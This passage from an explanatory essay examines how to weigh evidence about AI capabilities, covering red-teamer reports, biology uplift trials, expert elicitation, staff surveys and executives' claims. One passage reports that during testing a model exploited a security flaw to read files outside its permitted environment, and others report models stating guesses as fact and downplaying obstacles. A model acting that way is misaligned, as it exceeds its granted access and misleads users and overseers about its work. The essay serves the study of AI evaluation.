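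Arena provides better evidence that people can perceive a decline where there is none, since its voters grew harsher towards models that had not changed. Companies also have more reason to publish a long account when they have found and fixed a fault than when they have found nothing, so the confirmed cases don't show how often complaints are right. Suppose a service has a real fault in two months of the year, and complaints surge in both of those months and in four of the other ten. Only two of the six surges then coincide with a real fault. The company should still investigate every surge, because ignoring them would mean missing both faults.

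Anthropic credited users who reported problems through the program or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Such reports are much more useful than a general sense of decline because the company can run the examples itself.

### What practice can teach

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the field has regular patterns and the expert gets prompt feedback from which to learn them. These conditions largely explain why experience helps with some judgments about AI and not with others.

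People who write with language models meet both conditions for recognizing AI prose. They know which text the model wrote, so each output is a labeled example, and the models consistently overuse the same words. That is probably how Russell's five readers became so accurate without training from the researchers.

A programmer who uses AI learns within seconds whether the code runs, but may learn only months later whether it is easy to maintain, and never learns how long the task would have taken without AI. We should therefore expect experienced programmers to be fairly good judges of which small programs a system can write, but to remain poor judges of how much time it saves them. Checking a translation into one's own language gives quick feedback, much as running code does. Asking for medical or investment advice gives worse feedback than either, because the outcome comes late and often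 depends on luck.

The patterns also have to last long enough to be worth learning. A developer may replace a model after a few months, and a rule that worked well can suddenly fail, as it did for the reader whom o1-Pro fooled. An opinion based on years of experience with AI may therefore draw on little experience with the current version.

People can create some of the missing feedback themselves. A programmer could list her tasks in advance, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each one, and time them, as METR's participants did. But she would need many tasks to get a precise estimate. With 246 tasks, METR's estimate of the slowdown had a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, and with 25 tasks her margin would be roughly three times as wide.

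## How much weight can a red-teamer's report bear?

The red-teamers who probe a system for its developer often know a subject such as virology. A red-teamer asks harder questions than most users do, so her report should be better evidence than theirs, but how much better depends on what she includes. If she gets a system to break into a test computer, she can supply the prompts, settings and output so that someone else can repeat the attempt. Readers have nothing to repeat if she writes only that the system felt like a capable colleague.

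A red-teamer may grade the system on a fixed scale or describe a weakness that kept coming up. The grade looks more exact, but it is still an impression unless the red-teamer checked the system's answers against something other than their own judgment.

The public mostly sees these reports in system cards, where developers describe how they tested a new model. For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked over a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, to explore how much the model could help someone cause catastrophic harm. The specialists graded this help, or uplift, from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no more help than textbooks and a simple web search, and a 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant rare insights that few experts could offer. The median grade was 2. Two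 biology specialists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

Such grades affect safety decisions. If at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign that the model could help create new kinds of weapons. The grades matter more as models reach top scores on automated tests. Anthropic left out the biology tests that an earlier model had mastered, and dropped another because red-teaming had replaced it. In its June card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its judgment about biological risk "much less clear" than for previous models.

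OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the findings of outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, under separate headings, so readers can tell them from the company's own.

### One success and sixty failures

One verified success proves that the system has an ability. Verifying it means checking that the result works and that the red-teamer didn't supply the decisive step herself. But one success doesn't show that the system is reliable. If it succeeds once in 60 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 9%.

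Failing to find an ability is much weaker evidence. Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of 60 failures in a row is then (1 − p)⁶⁰, and we can ask how large p would have to be for that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

If all 60 attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 4.9%. At any higher rate, 60 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes, or 5% here.

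A system with a success rate below 5% can still be dangerous. If it succeeds 2% of the time, it has about a 30% chance of failing 60 times in a row, but someone who makes enough attempts will probably get a success, as with theorem proving. They also have to recognize the success, which is easy when the output is a program that breaks into a computer but hard when it is a biological plan.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the red-teamer tried. Sixty rewordings of the same poor prompt may all fail for the same reason, which would make them closer to one attempt than to 60 independent ones. They don't show what the system would do with a better prompt or another tool.

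Researchers often make far fewer than 60 attempts. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, working alone with extra tools, write five plans for a difficult laboratory procedure, and every plan contained at least three errors that would each guarantee failure. By the same formula, five failures put the upper limit on the success rate at 45%. The true rate is probably much lower, because a plan with three fatal errors is further from working than a plan with one, but that is a judgment, since the formula counts only failed plans.

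### Under-testing

Red-teamers may find nothing because they under-tested the system, meaning that poor prompts, too few attempts or missing tools kept them from drawing out its best performance.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Specialists with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. Yet the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. Anyone who judged the models by the novices' results would have rated them too low.

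A hint can also change the result. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records leading up to 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge. Writing such a hint requires knowing what matters in the records, so a novice couldn't have done it. A specialist might, and the low score would understate how useful the system is to her.

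Refusals cause another kind of under-testing, because a red-teamer who meets one learns something about the safeguards but nothing about the model's underlying ability. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, several biology scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed.

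More tools don't always change the result. Anthropic ran the five solo attempts by Mythos Preview partly to see whether people were getting the best from it. The solo plans averaged 4.0 fatal errors, and plans by biologists working with the model averaged 4.3. The comparison is rough with so few plans, but it doesn't suggest that the biologists were holding the model back by much.

### What a specialist can't tell from being helped

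When a specialist says a system helped her, she is comparing her work with what she would have managed without it, which she usually has to imagine. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its specialists have to judge what a search engine and the weaker models of that year would have given them.

In an exercise for the September card, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They may be right, since they had only 16 hours and most of the biologists didn't specialize in plant disease. But every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't test their claim. The programmers in METR's first trial were also sure that AI had helped them, but timing their work showed that it hadn't.

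The grade also depends on who is using the system. Specialists working with Mythos Preview consistently produced largely feasible plans, while every plan from biologists without that specialty had at least one critical shortcoming. Some of the feasibility evidently came from the specialists. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the uplift grades, but these have a similar problem. A specialist may underrate a system's value to a novice because she learns little from it herself, or overrate it because she corrects errors that a novice wouldn't.

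Several specialists concluded that Mythos Preview helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field. The September exercises support the warning. Some of the model's figures turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward.

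Specialists can also disagree widely about the same model. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. Their grades average 2, which none of them gave. The biology specialists' median grade was 2, the same as for Mythos Preview five months earlier. The newer model may have been no more helpful in practice, the five-point scale may be too coarse to register the improvement, or the panels may have differed.

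Finally, a specialist can't be sure from reading a plan that it would work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one way OpenAI has tried to check a model's scientific judgment against real outcomes. The company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model couldn't have read the results beforehand, and its estimates can be scored without anyone judging whether its reasoning sounds plausible. But it's harder to score how well a model helps someone carry out an experiment than how well it predicts the result.

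### Trials with novices

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, a comparison that a specialist has to imagine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modeled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of the time and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

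Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This result surprised many specialists, who had forecast a larger effect, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers.

With only nine finishers, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group might have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the internet group. Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. Sixty-nine percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves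 less weight than the main result.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Only the group with AI could check its impressions of AI's help against the results of its experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

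The trial may have under-tested the models too. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. METR points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it, and so may underestimate what the model could do for more practiced users. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily did not reliably do better at growing cells.

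Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and notebooks and found a cause of the result that didn't involve bench work. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire at the bench. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original scoring counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as choosing correctly. But many had requested wrong materials as well as right ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so a lack of practical skill may have caused fewer of the failures than the first count suggested.

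The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts much better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though rereading transcripts can't show how much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites the 2025 trial as evidence on novices' laboratory work, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have followed.

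In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience also warn against counting on inexperience as a protection. This is specialist opinion, but the trial gives it some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

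### Do the specialists and the trials agree?

The specialists in the April card graded a newer model than the laboratory trial used, so a difference in results could come from the model. A trial in the same card gives a fairer comparison. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete plan for the difficult procedure that Mythos Preview also attempted alone. Twelve of them used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible fatal errors.

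| Evidence | Who used the AI | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, mid-2025 models | Novices | Internet only | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
| Computer-based study | Novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Planning trial, Mythos Preview | Biologists with PhDs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 fatal errors, against 6.6 |
| Specialists' grades, Mythos Preview | Specialists | What 2023 tools could do | Median of 2 out of 4 |

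The specialists' grades fit the planning trial fairly well. They had said that the model saved real time but that its plans still needed substantial outside expertise. The biologists who used it wrote significantly better plans than the internet group, but none of their plans was complete. The trial's figures are rough, though. In an earlier trial, people using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than people using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

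The larger gap is between work at a computer, where the novices in Zhang's study gained a great deal, and work at a bench, where the laboratory trial could confirm little gain. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A specialist who reads a model's answers is judging the part of the work that models do best. Her grade may be accurate for that part but still be weak evidence of what a novice could accomplish in a laboratory.

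Trials are too slow to replace specialists. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

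### Why probe without a plan?

A fixed test can detect only what its designers thought to look for. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model use a security flaw to read files outside the environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but the model's score on the assigned task would not have revealed it. Similarly, OpenAI's automated tests did not detect what made some testers uneasy about the GPT-4o update.

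Open-ended probing can also reveal how a system fails. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview noticed that it preferred elaborate plans to simple ones, and that it built on a user's bad idea instead of questioning it. In a separate trial, the graders of ten biologists' plans independently noticed the second fault. Agreement between two groups who did different work is much better evidence than one tester's remark.

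Testers don't always agree. Anthropic's own scientists found that Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas, while the combined feedback from red-teamers was that it played down real obstacles until someone challenged it. The scientists may have challenged it more, or asked about different things. A general description like "it pushes back" can't settle this, but giving the model 50 flawed plans and counting how many it questions could.

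The specialists in Anthropic's April exercise also scored the model on eight abilities that earlier, open-ended red-teaming had identified as weak points. These scores made it easier to compare one model with the next.

### What a report has to state

A reader can weigh a red-teamer's report only if it gives the following:

- how many hours the red-teamers worked, and between which dates;
- which version of the system they used, with which tools, and whether its safeguards were on;
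- how many attempts they made at each task, including the ones that failed;
- what they compared the system with, such as a search engine, an older model or a person working alone;
- who scored the results, by what rule, and whether the scorer knew who had used AI.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it matters which version a red-teamer tested and when. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got access to the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and finished its report on November 13. It tested the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one of the tests, an early version with OpenAI's outer filters turned off rarely refused dangerous requests, while the versions with full safeguards always refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that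 refused every request. A report that said only "the model rarely refuses" would have been wrong about the product OpenAI released on November 17, because it described only one early version.

Anthropic's April card meets most of these requirements for its planning trial by reporting group sizes, hours, a comparison group and a scoring rule. For the specialists' red-teaming, it gives the grading scale but not the hours or the number of attempts. The absence of any 4s would be fairly informative if each specialist had spent two weeks with the model, but much less so if each had spent an afternoon.

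## What does asking experts for numbers add?

If a virologist says that a model "would help a novice a lot", no later event can prove her wrong, because she hasn't said how much she means by "a lot". In expert elicitation, researchers instead ask questions that have a right answer, such as how many of 100 novices with the model will finish three laboratory tasks. During the 2025 laboratory trial, the organizers had the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collect forecasts of the results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Many of the experts expected a larger effect than the trial found, and because they gave numbers, their error can be measured.

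In a full elicitation, the organizers first reword each question until every expert reads it the same way. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the experts themselves clarified and revised several of the questions. Each expert then makes an estimate alone, so that a senior or talkative colleague can't sway the others. In many procedures, the experts then compare their reasons and may revise their estimates. If the true answer becomes known, the organizers score the estimates against it.

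### Cooke's classical model

The organizers also have to combine the estimates, either by taking a plain average or by giving some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke, who studies risk, proposed setting the weights with seed questions, whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. In the Brexit study, the experts estimated future changes in food prices, and the seed questions were about past changes.

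For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 45% chance of falling between the low and the middle, a 45% chance of falling between the middle and the high, and a 5% chance of falling above the high. Over 20 questions, the true values should therefore fall into these four ranges about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

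The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by luck:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell into a range, and p is the share that should have. The sum is over the four ranges, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard measure of how far counts vary by chance.

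An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is calibration times informativeness, scaled so the weights add up to 100%. The organizers can also exclude anyone whose calibration is too low. The table shows three imaginary experts.

| Expert | True values in each range | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
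|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Carla | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 8% |

Ben's ranges are so narrow that the truth fell outside them six times instead of the expected two. Carla's are so wide that it never did. Suppose the three estimate the chance that a model will pass a certain test by next summer at 20% (Asha), 60% (Ben) and 40% (Carla). The plain average is 40%. With Cooke's weights, the average is 0.80 × 20 + 0.12 × 60 + 0.08 × 40, or about 26%.

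The weights can depend on very few questions. If the truth had fallen outside Ben's ranges four times instead of six, in the pattern 2, 8, 8, 2, his calibration would have been 0.62 and his weight about 45%.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which the weights beat a plain average in 44 of 45 studies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cooke and Goossens graded both methods with the same formula and seed questions they used to set the weights. A fairer test would set the weights on some questions and grade the result on others.

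In another experiment by the same pair, teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness. So the scores do reflect real expertise, but it is hard to measure reliably with a short list of questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites one critic who thinks the method probably needs more than ten seed questions. Two others calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

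Critics also object that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, which means that an expert may score better by misreporting her beliefs. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines another problem, that the seed questions may be related. This would matter a great deal for AI, because someone who expects slow progress will guess too low on every benchmark at once. Twenty seed questions about benchmarks may then be worth only a few independent ones. The paper's correction lowers the number of questions that the formula counts.

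Questions about past benchmark scores are easy to write, but experts who are well calibrated on them may not be well calibrated about an epidemic caused with an AI system's help, which no past event resembles. When there are few seed questions, or they are far from the real subject, a plain average of the experts' estimates is probably safer.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

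An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date experts gave for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than their date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Picturing a machine performing surgery may make full automation seem more distant. People may also have considered whether society would let machines take these jobs, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

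*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found this gap, in a survey where 352 researchers answered similar questions. They estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that all labor would be automated within 122 years.

Neither date is very reliable, because a change of wording can move it so far. Comparing answers to the same question over time is more informative. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, so researchers had come to expect faster progress whichever question they answered.

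Organizers can also misreport an answer by forgetting how they worded the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly collects forecasts about AI from over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In one early question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later agree that a given scenario had come true. The first report treated their answers as the probability that the scenario would happen. But a panelist could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. She would then answer 20% for rapid progress, even though she thought it had no chance of happening. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

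### AI experts' record

AI has often achieved difficult test results sooner than experts expected. In the institute's 2022 tournament, subject specialists gave about a 9% chance, and superforecasters about 2%, that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' models did so in July 2025.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts' accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The specialists' 9% forecast scores (1 − 0.09)² = 0.83 and the superforecasters' 2% scores 0.96, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 9% chance happen about one time in eleven.

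Specialists in biology made a similar mistake about a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most of those the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed thought that AI would not match a top-performing team of virologists until after 2030, at least five years later. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey, if not before it.

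Specialists can also overrate AI. They guessed too low about a written test, but the forecasters for the laboratory trial expected the same kind of model, from o3's generation, to help novices at the bench more than it did. Raising every expert forecast would have improved the first estimate but made the second one worse.

LEAP should eventually provide a better record, since many of its questions will have clear answers within a few years. An early summary reported that leaders in the AI industry expected much faster change than the other experts or the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question in the same words shows whether opinions have changed, because new wording could itself change the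 answers.

### From test scores to risk

A safety decision depends on how much harm a model might do, which a test score doesn't directly measure. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical abilities, including matching the top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

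The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now that o3 has matched the virologists, because that higher figure assumed other abilities as well. The specialists were also imagining a model of the 2030s, which they would expect to be better at much else besides troubleshooting questions. o3 reached the score early and may not have those other improvements.

Events can hardly show which figure is right. Ten years without such an epidemic would be consistent with both, since the chance of that is 97% at a risk of 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%.

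Another approach splits an attack into steps and asks experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at each one with the help of a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, piloted this in 2025 using Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Smaller questions are easier to answer, but errors in the estimates multiply when they are combined. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds about 6% of the time, but experts who put each step at 60% would estimate 13%, about double the actual risk.

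Such a link also stops working once models reach the maximum score. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic gave it, on all ten attempts at each. A stronger model can't score higher, so an estimate of danger based on the score would be the same for both models.

### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic had the same problem with its tests of AI research. Its safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By late 2025 its models had passed most of the tests it had used to rule out that ability, so it began asking its staff. The table gives their answers from three system cards, with speed-ups as multiples of what people could do without the model.

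| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | None said it could fully do so | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 2 said already, 3 likely within three months, 11 unlikely | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said already, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Geometric mean about 4× |

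The first survey came closest to a proper elicitation. Participants spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work and took notes. Anthropic also set a rule that it would consider the threshold uncrossed if fewer than half of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median speed-up was below threefold. Using the median was sensible, since a few very high answers can pull up a mean, and it mattered because the mean was above three.

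Anthropic had no such rule for Opus 4.6, although it says that its decision rested mainly on the survey. It asked the 16 respondents whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement within three months, given improvements to its tools and the software around it. Five gave answers that pointed towards yes. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because several had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. It reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. After these follow-ups, Anthropic counted none of the 16 as a yes.

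METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes nearly every step. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would still have been none out of 16 if every employee had thought the chance was an alarming 40%. Anthropic told staff, in the survey's title and opening lines, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, and expected Anthropic to correct its report.

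Following up on odd answers is good practice, since experts in an elicitation are supposed to discuss and revise their answers. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, and some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misread the threshold, perhaps as harder to meet than it was. METR, which had seen only summaries of the follow-ups, found no sign of strong pressure, so it rated this a minor issue. It considered the coarse answer options a more serious problem, and recommended letting people give any percentage, or at least adding a "very unlikely" option for below 1%.

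METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. The survey's conclusion could still be correct even though the survey was poor, and people outside Anthropic were able to check it. They had much less chance to check with Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners.

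In the Mythos Preview survey, Anthropic suspected that the high answers would again fall after a follow-up conversation, but this time it didn't hold one. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 employees had given high answers for Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 did so for Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The groups are too small to compare closely, and the staff may have raised their standards, as Arena's voters did. But the answers showed little of the improvement that was clear in the benchmarks. Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's daily use of the model.

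### What does "four times as productive" mean?

Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that Anthropic didn't publish the question it asked. The answer could mean, for example, that staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, or that AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone do all their work, including meetings, four times as fast. The second claim is far stronger, because the work people do with AI includes many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI increased the value of their work much less than its speed.

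The post's author guesses that the true figure in the stronger sense is about 1.55, and offers a rough formula for what such figures imply:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

L is how many times faster the staff work. The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. The final 1/3 is the progress from larger training runs. AI progress goes about 1.75 times as fast as it would without AI if L = 4, and 1.18 times as fast if L = 1.55. The constants are uncertain.

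Anthropic agrees that a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress. But it estimates that doubling would take a gain of roughly 40×, while under the formula, 5.3× would be enough. A gap this large suggests either that Anthropic's staff were not reporting the stronger kind of gain or that the company has a very different model of research.

There are other reasons to doubt the figure. When METR tested a later model, it suspected that the reports for Mythos Preview were too high, according to a comment quoted in Anthropic's September card. That would fit METR's first trial, in which programmers misjudged their own speed. Who answers also matters. A separate Anthropic survey of 132 employees found a self-reported gain of 50%, half the median gain that the heavy users reported for Opus 4.5, though the two groups had not used the same models.

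Anthropic checked some of its staff's more specific claims. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, several people said that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The company acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that people had overlooked.

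Anthropic's later cards rely less on surveys. In June, the company gave no count of staff opinions on Mythos 5 and instead published mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses, including 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. The September card added results from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench uses a fixed set of problems and a scoring rubric, but the 85% threshold is still a judgment.

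### Experts who saw the same demonstration

Ten experts who agree are less convincing if they formed their opinions from the same evidence. Suppose a company shows all ten the same five tasks, and the model succeeds at every one. Together the experts have seen only five examples, too few to rule out a success rate of 55%. If each had seen a different five, drawn at random, the panel would have seen 50, and a model with a 55% success rate would almost never get them all right. If the company chose the original five tasks because the model had succeeded at them, showing them to even a hundred experts would add little.

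The same point applies when experts read the same papers or talk to one another, and there is a formula for it. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, an average over n of them is only as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, 16 experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. With 1,600 experts the figure is 2.0, so inviting more hardly helps. Nobody has measured the correlation among Anthropic's staff, but they use the same tools, work on related code and hear about each other's successes. Any bias they all share, such as a hope that the company's model is good, adds further error.

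Organizers can make experts' estimates less correlated by giving each expert different tasks to try, including some that the developer didn't choose, and by collecting estimates before the experts talk to each other. They can also ask each expert to list the demonstrations and reports behind their estimate. If 12 of 16 experts name the same launch video, a reader knows to count those 12 estimates as little more than one opinion.

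## What can be learned from an executive's claims?

Executives at AI companies know more about their systems than almost any outside expert, because they see unreleased models and internal results. They also benefit when people believe them. An executive's claims therefore reflect both what she has seen and what she wants her audience to think. Her confidence doesn't help a listener separate the two, because her job requires her to sound sure.

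### Which way do the incentives push?

Claims of great ability attract investors and customers. They also help recruit researchers, many of whom want to work where the best models are. So most listeners expect an executive to exaggerate, and at a product launch they are probably right.

In other settings an executive may gain by understating what a system can do. A company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to tell a legislature that its model is an ordinary tool, and one facing a lawsuit over bad advice will regret having called its product an expert. Rivals can also learn from what an executive says. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

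An executive's warning that a model is dangerous can both invite regulation and advertise the model's power.

Sometimes a contract makes money depend on what an AI system is called. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, some of the companies' rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. When they revised the agreement in October 2025, they required an independent panel to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it, so neither company had to rely on the other's claim.

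An executive's admissions are usually better evidence than boasts, but only when they could really harm the executive or the company. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5. According to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, users had by then complained so much about the model's colder manner that OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o. Altman's admission risked little because the problem was already well known.

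### Would they have said it anyway?

A listener can weigh a claim by asking how likely the executive would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it tells the listener how far to change her mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

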